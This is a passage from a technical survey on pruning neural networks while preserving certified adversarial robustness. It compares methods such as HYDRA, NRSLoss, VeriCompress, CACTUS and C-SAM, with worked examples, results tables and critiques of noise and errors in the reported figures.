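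2. Give every weight a starting score, which is the weight divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer and multiplied by √(6/fan-in). Fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit of the layer.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores for 20 epochs. Each forward pass uses only the weights with the highest absolute scores, but the backward pass updates every score, so a weight that has dropped out can return.
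4. Set the weights outside the final selection to zero, removing the same fraction from every layer.
5. Train the remaining weights for another 100 epochs with the robust loss, starting from the values they had in the dense network.

The starting scores strongly affect accuracy. In a test with adversarial training at 99% sparsity, the network classified 41.7% of the attacked images correctly when it started from the scores of step 2, 36% to 37% when it started from random scores, and 34.1% with magnitude pruning.

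For certified robustness, Sehwag and colleagues used CROWN-IBP as the robust loss. This form of IBP training starts with tighter linear bounds and gradually shifts to plain IBP. They compared HYDRA with magnitude pruning followed by the same retraining, on networks with 0.21 million and 2.46 million weights. The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with IBP as the verifier.

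| Weights kept | Small network, magnitude | Small network, HYDRA | Large network, magnitude | Large network, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53.3 / 42.0 | 53.3 / 42.0 | 58.0 / 45.5 | 58.0 / 45.5 |
| 10% | 53.5 / 42.4 | 53.5 / 42.9 | 58.9 / 46.9 | 59.1 / 47.0 |
| 5% | 49.7 / 40.3 | 49.5 / 40.0 | 57.2 / 46.1 | 57.8 / 46.2 |
| 1% | 19.8 / 17.3 | 34.6 / 29.5 | 42.9 / 34.6 | 47.7 / 39.4 |

The learned mask makes almost no difference until 99% of the weights are pruned. Over both networks and two datasets (the other is SVHN, photographs of house numbers), HYDRA's average gain in certified accuracy was 2.0 points, and more than four fifths of it came from the 99% level. At 90% sparsity, certified retraining kept or slightly improved the dense network's accuracy with either way of choosing weights. The improvement may be noise, since the paper gives 47.0% in one table and 46.1% in another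 for what appears to be the same large network at 90%.

How much a learned mask helps depends on the training loss. It helped more with MixTrain, an older certified training method based on linear relaxations. At 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the large network kept 45.3% certified accuracy with HYDRA, which learns the mask, and 39.3% with magnitude pruning.

HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning at 99% sparsity disappeared in an independent rerun. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) reports results from running the released HYDRA code with CROWN-IBP on SVHN and the large network. With 1% of the weights left, magnitude pruning reached 47.47% certified accuracy and HYDRA 44.14%, whereas Sehwag and colleagues had reported 38.2% for magnitude pruning and 42.8% for HYDRA. In the rerun, magnitude pruning also did better with 1% of the weights than with 5%, so the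 results are probably noisy, and it is worth running magnitude pruning alongside HYDRA for comparison.

### Penalizing unstable neurons

The same 2022 researchers developed a pruning method that targets unstable neurons. If such a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the ReLU and the upper line of its linear relaxation enclose a triangle of area ½ · (−l) · u. The relaxed network can produce outputs in this triangle that the real one cannot. For h₂ in the example, the line is 0.1 above the ReLU when the input is 0, which accounts for the whole gap between the relaxed bound of 0.25 and the true 0.35. A stable neuron has no triangle and adds no such error. This keeps the ranges entering later layers narrower, so fewer neurons there become unstable.

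The product −l · u is twice the area of the triangle, so it can serve as a penalty. An earlier loss, RS loss, uses −tanh(1 + l · u), which is close to 1 for a very unstable neuron and close to −1 for a safely stable one. This causes trouble in networks with batch normalization, where each channel's signals are rescaled by a learned factor γ. Training can lower the penalty merely by shrinking γ, which also weakens channels that the network needs. The researchers' alternative, NRSLoss, removes the effect of γ:

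NRSLoss = −tanh(1 + l · u / γ²)

Training does not adjust γ in response to this term. For l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the penalty is −0.74 if γ = 1 and 0.995 if γ = 0.1. At a given product l · u, the term therefore mostly pushes neurons in channels with a small γ to become stable, and these neurons contribute little to the output.

The weights and the mask then come from iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network with the certified loss plus 0.01 times NRSLoss.
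2. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in the convolutional layers.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training.
4. Repeat, 16 times in all.

Each round starts from the initial weights and runs for the same number of epochs, so any gain over the dense network does not come from extra training. Resetting the weights also worked better than retraining from the current weights, which collapsed by the third round.

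On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the dense network trained with a version of CROWN-IBP reached 54.1% standard and 43.0% certified accuracy. Iterative magnitude pruning raised these to 61.0% and 50.1% with 13% of the convolutional weights left, and adding NRSLoss gave 62.2% and 51.2% with 21% left. These are averages over five seeds on 200 images, using the β-CROWN verifier (the branch-and-bound part of α,β-CROWN) with a limit of 300 seconds per image. At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy rose less, from 29.3% to 31.5%.

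The researchers verified every network in the sequence and reported the best one, so these figures are not results for a size chosen in advance. They also used the same 200 images to choose the network and to evaluate it. That may not matter much for the gain of seven or eight points over the dense network, but the 1.1 points that NRSLoss adds to magnitude pruning amount to about two images.

The sparsities also need to be converted to fractions of the whole network, because the unstructured methods did not prune the fully connected layers. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the convolutional layers hold about 464,000 of the network's 670,000 weights. Keeping 21% of the convolutional weights leaves 45% of all weights, and keeping 3%, the lowest level, still leaves about a third.

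NRSLoss helps mainly when the verifier uses branch-and-bound. With IBP as the verifier, certified accuracy was 47.2% without NRSLoss and 47.3% with it. This fits the explanation, since IBP doesn't use relaxation lines or split neurons. Greater stability can also come with lower certified accuracy. RS loss produced more stable networks than NRSLoss but only 46.3% certified accuracy. If every neuron is stable within an input's box, the network is linear there, and too much stability limits what it can learn.

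Pruning appears to help adversarially trained networks more. On CIFAR-10, it raised their certified accuracy from 1.5% to as much as 26.0%, but standard accuracy fell from 82.4% to 56.9%. The dense network with certified training had 43.0% certified accuracy and almost the same standard accuracy as the pruned network, so pruning is a poor substitute for certified training. The researchers also claimed that some sparse networks, which they called certified lottery tickets, match their dense originals on both measures. In the journal version of *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2023), they claim only that such networks may exist.

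### FaShapley

*FaShapley* (Kang, Li and Li, 2023) scores each weight by its contribution to the result, based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's result among its members. A member's share is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join. A network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible groups of weights, so *FaShapley* approximates the value from gradients.

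The exact calculation is feasible for the four first-layer weights of the example. We measure the result by IBP's lower bound on the margin at (1, 1) for ε = 0.1, which is −1.9 with no weights and 0.15 with all four. The weight 2 contributes 1.8, the weights 0.5 and −1 contribute 0.45 each, and the weight 1 contributes −0.65. Only the weight 1 has a negative contribution, and it is the one whose removal raises the bound.

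*VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2024) describes FaShapley's score as the absolute value of a weight multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Up to a common factor, the scores are 1.8 for the weight 2, 0.45 for 0.5, 1.1 for 1 and 0.9 for −1. The weight 0.5 now has the lowest score, but it is the wrong one to prune here. The absolute value removes the distinction between harmful and useful weights, and the gradient doesn't account for the point at which h₂ switches off. These errors may partly cancel over a whole training set, and later retraining can repair some of the damage.

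FaShapley otherwise follows HYDRA's sequence of pretraining, scoring and retraining. The main difference is that it ranks scores across the entire network, so it can prune some layers more than others, whereas HYDRA prunes the same fraction of each layer. FaShapley can remove individual weights or whole filters.

### VeriCompress and structured pruning

Kaur and colleagues argue that HYDRA and FaShapley do poorly when pruning has to remove whole filters and neurons. Removing a filter deletes many weights at once, including useful ones, and the later retraining has to work with whatever is left. VeriCompress therefore has no dense pretraining and learns the structure and the weights together:

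1. Initialize a large network at random and set a budget for the number of weights.
2. Rank the filters and neurons of each layer by the ℓ₂ norm of their weights, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero until the network meets the budget. A formula based on layer size sets the share that each layer loses.
3. Train with CROWN-IBP while ε rises from zero. The zeroed units take part in weight updates, so they can become active again.
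4. Repeat the ranking and zeroing at regular intervals, which brings the network back within the budget.
5. Delete the inactive units after the last epoch. No retraining is necessary.

Kaur and colleagues add no penalty to encourage small weights, because CROWN-IBP already pushes many weights almost to zero. This may also explain why magnitude pruning did well against HYDRA at moderate sparsity.

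The comparison uses CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with IBP as the verifier. The large network has seven layers and 17.2 million weights, and the small one has four layers and 0.215 million. The table gives standard and certified accuracy after structured pruning.

| | Large, 20% kept | Large, 10% kept | Small, 50% kept | Small, 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 66.3 / 47.0 | 66.3 / 47.0 | 54.3 / 42.9 | 54.3 / 42.9 |
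| HYDRA | 52.1 / 39.8 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 44.2 / 32.5 | 32.5 / 22.0 |
| FaShapley | 55.5 / 43.9 | 19.5 / 14.2 | 46.7 / 36.9 | 32.1 / 26.8 |
| VeriCompress | 59.1 / 44.9 | 55.1 / 43.8 | 52.1 / 42.2 | 50.6 / 41.0 |

With 10% of the large network left, HYDRA's network does no better than guessing among ten classes. Including SVHN, Kaur and colleagues report that their method beats the better baseline by an average of 15.1 points in standard accuracy and 9.8 in certified accuracy, but these averages depend heavily on the settings where the baselines' accuracy collapses. The certified gain averages 3.4 points at the larger of the two sizes they tested for each network and 16.2 at the smaller. For the large CIFAR-10 network at 20%, the gain is 1.0 point with an error margin of 2.72. They could not reproduce FaShapley's results from its code, so they took the baseline figures from its paper, and differences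 in training may account for part of the gap.

Sehwag and colleagues' own test supports the criticism of HYDRA, though it measured robustness with attacks instead of certificates. Removing half the filters of an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under attack from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning.

The comparison lacks an important baseline, a small dense network trained normally. The dense four-layer network in the table reaches 54.3% standard and 42.9% certified accuracy with 0.215 million weights. VeriCompress reaches 55.1% and 43.8% by pruning the large network to about 1.6 million weights, more than seven times as many, and the accuracy difference is within the error margins. On SVHN, however, the compressed large network did clearly better than the small dense one. A practitioner who only needs to limit the number of weights should still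 try a smaller architecture first, although networks with equal numbers of weights can differ greatly in running time.

On a Google Pixel 6 phone, removing 90% of the large network's weights cut its memory use from 68.8 to 13.7 megabytes and its time per image from 6.4 to 3.5 milliseconds. The same sparsity cut a ResNet's time from 4.54 to 0.81 milliseconds. These are speedups of 1.8 and 5.6 times, so anyone with a speed target has to measure speed on the device. Training took about a third as long as it did with the pruning-based methods for the same number of epochs. Kaur and colleagues chose the interval between rankings with an automatic tuning tool, which adds training runs.

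### Linearity grafting, which does not compress

Recent work on unstable neurons aims more at easier verification than at smaller networks. Linearity grafting, which Tianlong Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the ReLU of selected neurons with a line γx + ω, with learned slope γ and offset ω. A verifier can treat the line exactly, so these neurons need neither relaxation nor splitting.

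In the example, we can replace the ReLU of h₂ with 0.5x + 0.05. The margin becomes 1.5·x₁ + x₂ − 1.95, and its minimum over the box at ε = 0.1 is 0.30. A linear verifier can prove this value without branching, whereas it could prove only 0.25 for the original network. The true worst margin fell from 0.35 to 0.30, so the network is slightly less robust but easier to certify. It keeps all its weights and gains two numbers, the line's slope and offset. Grafting therefore does not compress a network, although pruning a neuron is the special case in which both numbers are zero.

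Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose which neurons to graft by their effect on the local Lipschitz constant, which holds within a single input's box. They start from an adversarially trained network and work backward from the last layer. A neuron's score is the width of its range times the largest absolute weight connecting it to an already selected neuron in the next layer. They graft lines onto the high-scoring unstable neurons and retrain with adversarial examples. An optional slope loss pushes the remaining unstable neurons toward being always on or always off.

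On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, grafting raised certified accuracy from 36.7% to 51.6% and lowered standard accuracy from 80.1% to 73.2%, measured with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images. Training took 39 minutes. Certified training with the settings of the *CTBENCH* benchmark took 184 minutes and reached 58.3% certified and 71.0% standard accuracy.

The selection rule may contribute less than Han and Kim's theory implies. When they grafted the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest, certified accuracy was 51.7% instead of 52.0%, a difference of three images in 1,000. Their rule did better than the earlier one by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but worse on MNIST, where the version with the slope loss reached 81.8% certified accuracy and the earlier method 95.3%. At 8/255, their best certified accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 network was only 21.4%. The experiments with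 the slope loss also removed the smallest 30% of the weights, but to aid verification rather than to reach a target size.

### Choosing a method

Someone who has a dense certified network and needs no structured sparsity should start with magnitude pruning, removing the same fraction of weights from each layer and retraining with the certified loss that trained the dense network. The HYDRA experiments with CROWN-IBP suggest that more complex pruning brings little benefit up to about 90% sparsity. If magnitude pruning fails, or if the target is near 99%, learning HYDRA's pruning scores is worth trying, since it takes only 20 more epochs. HYDRA works with any robust loss, so the SABR loss could replace CROWN-IBP, but the HYDRA paper did not test this because it appeared two years before SABR.

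NRSLoss suits someone who has the compute for long training and will certify with branch-and-bound. The full sequence takes about 3,200 epochs, against 220 for HYDRA. Starting from a finished dense network saves little of this work, because the method resets the weights to their initial values after every round. If nobody saved those values, training has to start over.

The advice is different for structured sparsity. Without a dense network to start from, the options are VeriCompress and a small dense architecture, and it is worth trying both. With a dense certified network, pruning and retraining are still quick to test at mild levels, but the results above suggest that large cuts may destroy the network's accuracy. Network slimming, which penalizes the factors γ and removes the channels with the smallest values, is another candidate at mild levels. In the 2022 experiments, a CIFAR-10 network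 slimmed to 79% of its channels had 47.5% certified accuracy, against 43.0% for the dense one. Each removal of about 30% of the channels also roughly halved the verification time for certifiably trained networks.

If the only dense network available was adversarially trained, certified retraining is the safer route to deterministic certificates, with grafting as a faster option at small radii. Sehwag and colleagues also found that HYDRA's search can uncover a kind of robustness the network was not trained for. In an adversarially trained network, the search found a mask that keeps half the weights and reaches 63.6% certified accuracy under randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing certifies the majority answer over many noisy copies of an input, and its proof holds only with high probability, so this figure is not comparable with those above.

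All four pruning methods target one size at a time. HYDRA selects a fixed number of weights during every forward pass, and retraining then adapts the surviving weights to that selection. Each new size takes another 120 epochs, although the dense network can be reused. VeriCompress applies its budget from the first epoch, so each new budget requires repeating all 330 epochs that Kaur and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Five sizes take 700 epochs with HYDRA and 1,650 with VeriCompress, before any tuning. Iterative pruning with NRSLoss produces a network at each of its 16 levels, but each network has separately trained weights. The engineer has to store and certify each one separately, and the device has to load a different set of weights to switch sizes.

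## Training one network to stay certified at several pruning levels

A phone may have room for a large network at one moment and only a small one the next. The methods of the previous section need a separate training run and separate stored weights for each size. Xu and Singh propose CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets), which trains a single set of weights and obtains every size from it by magnitude pruning, without retraining. The device stores the full weights and sets the smallest ones to zero. Under one pruning rule the sizes are nested, so the weights kept at 70% sparsity are a subset of those kept at 50%. Each size still needs its own certificates.

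### From the robust loss to a network set

Ordinary robust training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average worst-case loss:

min_θ E [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here E is the average over the training examples, and the maximum runs over all x′ in the box around the input x. Pruning multiplies the weights by a mask m, which gives the network f_θ⊙m. Let M_s be the collection of all masks that set a fraction s of the weights to zero. The best pruned network at sparsity s uses the mask in M_s with the lowest average worst-case loss. To get weights that work at every sparsity up to some maximum, Xu and Singh average this best value over s:

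min_θ E_s [ min over m in M_s of E [ max L(f_θ⊙m(x′), y) ] ]

For a single s and fixed weights, HYDRA approximates the minimum over masks with learned scores. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible. The four first-layer weights of the two-neuron network allow only six masks at 50% sparsity, but the seven-layer network in the CACTUS experiments has about 17.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, and the number of masks that remove half of them has more than five million digits. Training would also have to repeat the search for every s and after every weight update.

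CACTUS replaces the search with a network set C, which contains the full network and one or more pruned versions that a fixed rule produces:

min_θ (1/|C|) · Σ over m in C of E [ max L(f_θ⊙m(x′), y) ]

The best mask at a given sparsity cannot have a higher loss than the mask the rule picks, so at each sparsity in the set the new objective is an upper bound on the old one. CACTUS therefore keeps the magnitude rule and adjusts the weights until its masks work well, instead of searching for a good mask.

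The worst-case loss is still too hard to compute, so each network in the set gets the usual mixture of ordinary and certified loss. With κ for the weight that Xu and Singh call λ, the CACTUS loss is

L = (1/|C|) · Σ over m in C of [ κ · L_std(f_θ⊙m) + (1 − κ) · L_SABR(f_θ⊙m) ]

L_std is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input. Xu and Singh call the whole expression an overapproximation of their objective. That would be true with IBP on the full box, but the SABR loss is not a sound bound.

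The two-neuron network shows how the set changes training. We use the input (1, 1) at ε = 0.1, with κ = 0 and the IBP loss on the full box to keep the arithmetic short. The set contains the full network, whose loss is 0.62, and the copy without the weight 0.5, whose loss is 0.85. If we train the full network alone, a gradient step raises the weights 2 and 0.5 by 0.42 times the learning rate each, because both feed h₁ in the same way. If we train the set, the step raises the weight 2 by 0.47 times the learning rate and the weight 0.5 by only 0.21. The pruned copy increases the update to the weight 2 but contributes nothing to the gradient of the weight 0.5, which it does not contain. Over many batches, this should concentrate the evidence for the correct class in the weights that survive pruning.

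### The training algorithm

Training for pruning works as follows:

1. Initialize the weights.
2. Take a batch of images and choose a sparsity.
3. Rank the current weights by absolute value across the whole network, and make a copy in which the smallest ones are zero.
4. For the full network and for the copy, compute the ordinary loss and the SABR loss. SABR needs an adversarial example, so each network needs its own PGD attack.
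5. Average the losses and update the shared weights.
6. Go back to step 2 with the next batch, until 100 epochs are complete.

The gradient passes straight through the mask because the pruned network's weights are a subset of the full network's. A pruned weight gets no gradient from the pruned network but still gets one from the full network, so it can grow past the threshold and rejoin the pruned network. The algorithm therefore has to recompute the mask at every batch, or the mask would no longer match the weights that the magnitude rule keeps.

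Anyone who reimplements CACTUS has to settle some details that the paper leaves open or describes inconsistently. Xu and Singh's pseudocode puts the weight update inside the loop over the network set, but their text puts it after the losses of all the networks have been computed. The text must be right, because with the update inside the loop, the second network's mask would be computed from outdated weights and the running total would include the first network's loss twice.

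The loss schedule is also unclear. Xu and Singh use only the ordinary loss for the first 250 batches, raise λ from 0 to 0.75 over the next 250, and then hold it constant. Their formula multiplies the ordinary loss by λ, so training would jump to pure certified loss at batch 251 and then gradually return to a mixture of 75% ordinary and 25% certified loss. The schedule makes more sense if λ multiplies the certified loss, which would reverse those final proportions. The two readings lead to very different networks, so anyone reimplementing the method should try both.

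On CIFAR-10, with batches of 32 images, the warm-up ends in the first third of the first epoch. Xu and Singh do not mention gradually increasing ε, which Gowal and colleagues found necessary for IBP training, or give the radius of SABR's small box. They use batch normalization in every layer except the last, with statistics from the unperturbed data. Pruning changes those statistics, but Xu and Singh do not say whether the full and pruned networks share them.

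In this architecture, the training rule can produce a pruned network that needs much less memory but runs nearly as slowly as it did before pruning. The architecture's five convolutional layers lead into a fully connected layer that, by the layer sizes in the paper, holds 97.6% of all the weights on CIFAR-10. Global pruning at 70% must therefore remove at least 69% of that layer, but it may remove almost nothing from the convolutional layers, which do about nine tenths of the multiplications.

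### How many networks the set needs

Xu and Singh compared five ways of choosing the pruned networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives the training time and the accuracy after pruning to 70% sparsity.

| Pruned networks trained alongside the full one | Minutes | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per batch, random sparsity from 25% to 75% | 416 | 51.94 | 32.46 |
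| Sparsity rising from 25% to 75% during training | 587 | 51.67 | 32.34 |
| Three fixed levels: 25%, 50%, 75% | 623 | 51.31 | 32.10 |
| Levels chosen from the distribution of weights | 734 | 51.78 | 32.29 |
| Five fixed levels from 15% to 75% | 1,124 | 51.89 | 32.51 |

Training at five fixed sparsity levels takes 2.7 times as long as training at one random level per batch and gives 0.05 points more certified accuracy. Certified accuracy varies by 0.41 points across the five strategies, less than the 1.08-point standard deviation between seeds for the one-random-level network at this sparsity. The results therefore don't show that any strategy is more accurate, and the fastest, one random level, is the sensible choice. It probably works because training is long. Over 100 epochs the network trains on about 156,000 batches, so every part of the sparsity range comes up thousands of times, even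 though each batch uses only one pruned network.

Drawing three random sparsities per batch gave 33.21% certified accuracy at 70% sparsity, the highest figure in these experiments, but the difference of 0.75 points is also smaller than the spread between seeds. So are the differences between set sizes of 2, 3, 5 and 7, which gave 32.46%, 33.21%, 32.67% and 32.34%. Xu and Singh conclude that larger sets do not always help, but noise explains the rise and fall equally well.

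Their descriptions of the random sparsity differ. In the main text, they draw it from three values, 25%, 50% and 75%. In the appendix, they draw it from the whole interval between 25% and 75%, or between 20% and 80% in the test of set sizes. If the main text is right, training never included a network at 70% sparsity, so the 70% results would test a level between two trained ones.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

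Xu and Singh trained with global unstructured pruning and tested with two other rules, global structured pruning (by ℓ₂ norm) and local unstructured pruning. Their baselines were an ordinary SABR network pruned by the same two rules, and HYDRA and NRSLoss, both starting from a SABR network. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, verified with α,β-CROWN.

| | Sparsity | HYDRA | NRSLoss | SABR, structured | CACTUS, structured | SABR, unstructured | CACTUS, unstructured |
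|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 50% | 97.21 | 97.82 | 95.09 | 97.16 | 93.88 | 95.39 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 70% | 95.14 | 96.21 | 95.73 | 96.02 | 87.68 | 95.61 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 50% | 91.76 | 90.25 | 87.14 | 93.15 | 85.52 | 92.52 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 70% | 88.25 | 90.67 | 86.61 | 91.87 | 80.35 | 90.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 50% | 62.16 | 61.24 | 56.87 | 62.57 | 58.08 | 63.16 |
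| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 70% | 61.29 | 61.88 | 54.92 | 61.63 | 57.27 | 64.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50% | 31.27 | 30.48 | 33.62 | 34.25 | 34.52 | 34.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 70% | 26.31 | 30.56 | 22.38 | 30.41 | 31.73 | 32.46 |

CACTUS has higher certified accuracy than the pruned SABR network in all 16 comparisons, by 4.7 points on average. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gain is 8 points for structured pruning to 70% but less than one point in the other three cases. At 2/255, it is between 5 and 7.5 points. SABR loses little from unstructured pruning at 8/255, so CACTUS has little to recover.

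CACTUS compares less favourably with the two pruning methods. Xu and Singh write that it has the best standard and certified accuracy at all pruning levels except one, where NRSLoss has slightly higher certified accuracy on MNIST. Their figures contradict this. CACTUS has the best standard accuracy in all 16 pruned cases, but NRSLoss has higher certified accuracy in seven of them, by 0.15 to 2.43 points. These seven include all four cases on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and structured pruning to 70% on CIFAR-10 at both radii. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, certified accuracy is 30.56% for NRSLoss and 30.41% for CACTUS. Even if we take the better of CACTUS's two pruning rules in every setting, NRSLoss has higher certified accuracy in two settings.

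Near-ties with NRSLoss are still a respectable result for CACTUS, because one CACTUS network covers both sparsities, whereas HYDRA and NRSLoss train separate weights for each. The structured cases are also harder for CACTUS than for the other two methods, if HYDRA and NRSLoss removed individual weights here as they do in their own papers. On CIFAR-10, where all three methods remove individual weights, CACTUS beats the better of HYDRA and NRSLoss by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

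However, the baselines may be weaker than they should be. HYDRA and NRSLoss both started from a SABR network, which has 35.13% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without pruning, the HYDRA network had 29.12% and the NRSLoss network 30.44%, so some part of the retraining must have lowered certified accuracy by five or six points. Xu and Singh call their versions best-effort reproductions. They also left out the baseline that a practitioner would try first for a single target size, which is to prune the SABR network by magnitude and retrain what remains with the SABR loss.

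At 2/255, unstructured pruning raised the CACTUS network's certified accuracy from 61.90% unpruned to 63.16% at 50% sparsity and 64.74% at 70%. Its standard accuracy also rose. The 70% sparse network had a higher certified accuracy than the unpruned SABR network, which reached 62.83%. The improvement from pruning could be real, since pruning can tighten a verifier's bounds, but Xu and Singh give no error bars at this radius.

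### Noise and errors in the reported figures

Xu and Singh report error bars only for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with local unstructured pruning, using three seeds. At 70% sparsity, certified accuracy is 32.46 ± 1.08 for CACTUS and 31.73 ± 1.24 for SABR. The difference of 0.73 points has a standard error of about 0.95, so these runs give no evidence of a gain. At 50% sparsity, the difference is 0.22 points, with a standard error of 0.85. Detecting a true gain of 0.73 points with 80% power would take about 40 seeds per method.

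Standard accuracy at 70% sparsity differs by more, 51.94 ± 0.87 against 49.96 ± 1.15. The difference is 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level with so few seeds. Xu and Singh argue that the improvements are not due to random variance because the standard deviations are comparable to those of the baselines, but that depends instead on the size of the difference relative to its standard error, which is small here.

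The 8-point gain under structured pruning is too large to be noise, unless structured pruning makes the spread between seeds several times wider. It is the best evidence for CACTUS at 8/255, and three more runs of the structured case would have settled whether the gain was noise.

Some of the other figures contain errors:

- For SABR on MNIST at ε = 0.1 with 70% structured pruning, certified accuracy (95.73%) is higher than standard accuracy (94.85%). This is impossible by definition.
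- The pruned CACTUS networks on MNIST have exactly the same four standard accuracies at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 (98.73%, 98.75%, 97.96% and 97.83%). The unpruned networks differ, at 99.15% and 98.67%, so the pruned figures for one radius are probably copies of those for the other.
- The unpruned SABR network at 8/255 has 52.38% standard and 35.13% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues published exactly these values for their own network, using a different verifier. Three new training runs are unlikely to average to the same two figures, so Xu and Singh may have taken them from the earlier paper, although they attach standard deviations to them.
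- In the comparison of set sizes, the SABR baseline appears to be shifted by one pruning level. The values under "uncompressed" (51.65% and 34.52%) are those of the 50% sparse SABR network in the main results, and the values under 50% are those of the 70% sparse network.

The shift in the last item favours CACTUS. At 70% sparsity, SABR's certified accuracy is 28.89% in the comparison of set sizes, so the gain from CACTUS is 3.57 points instead of the 0.73 in the main results. For unpruned networks, CACTUS is slightly better than SABR in that comparison but slightly worse in the main results. The main results are the better source for the gain at 8/255.

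### C-SAM and noise on the mask

CACTUS trains the weights with masks from one magnitude rule. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) adds random noise to the mask itself. Its method, C-SAM, builds on sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. He and Chen argue that such weights can tolerate small changes in value and still be sensitive to pruning, because pruning deletes connections entirely. C-SAM therefore looks for a mask whose neighbours also work well.

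The mask starts out soft, with a number between 0 and 1 for every weight, or for every channel in structured pruning. Before each evaluation, C-SAM adds noise to every entry, drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Three losses then steer the mask:

- The stability loss takes the class probabilities that the network gives an image under two independently noisy masks, and sums the squared differences. It equals twice the variance that the noise causes.
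- The ratio loss compares an image with a transformed version, for example the same face with a smile. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability and d half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the original. If Z is smaller than d, the top class cannot change, because the leader loses less than half the gap and no rival gains more than half. The loss grows smoothly with Z/d and gets steeper around Z/d = 1.
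- The consistency loss penalizes differences between the predictions under the soft mask and those under the final mask of zeros and ones. Without it, the search could find a soft mask that stops working once it is rounded.

In the two-neuron network, suppose noise leaves the mask entry for the weight 0.5 at 1 in one copy and lowers it to 0.5 in the other. At (1, 1) the margin drops from 0.6 to 0.35, the probability of class A drops from 0.65 to 0.59, and the stability loss is 0.007. The same noise on the weight 1 changes nothing because h₂ stays off, so the loss is zero. By this measure, the weight 1 is safer to change at this input, which agrees with the IBP calculation in the previous section.

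Training has three stages. The first trains the full network for 50 epochs with the ordinary loss, on a dataset that includes transformed images. The second freezes the weights and trains only the mask for 100 epochs, with the stability loss weighted five times as heavily as the other two and a small penalty that favours sparse masks. The third rounds the mask and retrains the surviving weights for 50 epochs with only the ordinary loss, which has no term to preserve the stability achieved by the mask search.

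The starting mask strongly affects the result, as it does for HYDRA. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, training from a random mask gave certificates for 59% of test images. The best starting mask, which gives the largest 30% of the weights in each layer an entry of 1 and scales down the rest, raised this to 74%. Making every entry proportional to the weight's size gave only 0.49% standard accuracy.

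He and Chen's certificates differ from those in the rest of the field. Each covers only one type of change, whose strength varies: a growing smile on a face, sunrise light on a flower, or fog over a CIFAR-10 image. Diffusion models generate the images for the first two. An image gets a certificate if the network has at least a 99.9% probability of classifying it correctly when the strength is random. An attacker who can choose the strength may still find a value that changes the answer, whereas an ε-box certificate guarantees that no change within the box does so.

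The proof is statistical and uses CC-Cert, a method Pautov and colleagues published in 2022. For any positive number t, the probability that Z reaches d is at most the average of exp(tZ) divided by exp(td). He and Chen estimate this average from 100 random transformations, repeat the estimate ten times and keep the largest result. They do this for about 500 values of t and use the lowest bound. They certify the image if that bound is below 0.1%.

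For a single fixed t, their formula puts the chance that the estimate is too low at about 1 in 1,000 per image. The formula assumes that exp(tZ) varies only moderately, which can fail at large t, and it does not account for choosing the most favourable of 500 values of t. Counting how often the answer changes avoids these assumptions but gives a weaker guarantee. If none of a thousand random transformations changes the answer, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of changes is below 0.3%, three times the rate in the certificate.

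The table gives the share of 100 test images with such a certificate, for a ResNet-18 trained with the larger number of transformed images.

| | CelebA-HQ, smile | Flowers-102, sunrise | CIFAR-10, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 71% | 81% | 86% |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% | 66% | 55% | 56% |
| C-SAM, 50% | 74% | 91% | 82% |
| Magnitude pruning, 70% | 46% | 36% | 46% |
| C-SAM, 70% | 63% | 90% | 67% |

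C-SAM beats magnitude pruning in every column, and by wide margins at 70% sparsity. It does not always match the unpruned network. Under fog on CIFAR-10, it falls 4 points below that network at 50% sparsity and 19 points below at 70%. With 100 images, a share near 74% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so C-SAM's 3-point lead over the unpruned network on faces means little. He and Chen also removed the losses one at a time and found drops of 6, 8 and 7 points for the stability, ratio and consistency loss. The differences between these drops are also too small to rank the losses, and the paper does not report the spread over seeds.

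The headline improvement of 42 points comes from GoogLeNet, another image network, on CelebA-HQ, where C-SAM reached 49% and magnitude pruning 7%. Magnitude pruning had also cut this network's standard accuracy from 67.2% to 44.1%, so the baseline was already weak. HYDRA also did poorly, with 48% of the faces certified at 50% sparsity, but here it was trained to resist small pixel changes rather than smiles.

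Much of the robustness comes from the training images. Adding 10,000 foggy pictures to the training set raised the unpruned CIFAR-10 network from 26% to 80% certified, without any special loss. The networks train on the same kind of transformation that the test applies. A buyer who sees "certified robust" used about C-SAM should therefore ask which transformation the certificate covers and whether the deployed system will encounter others.

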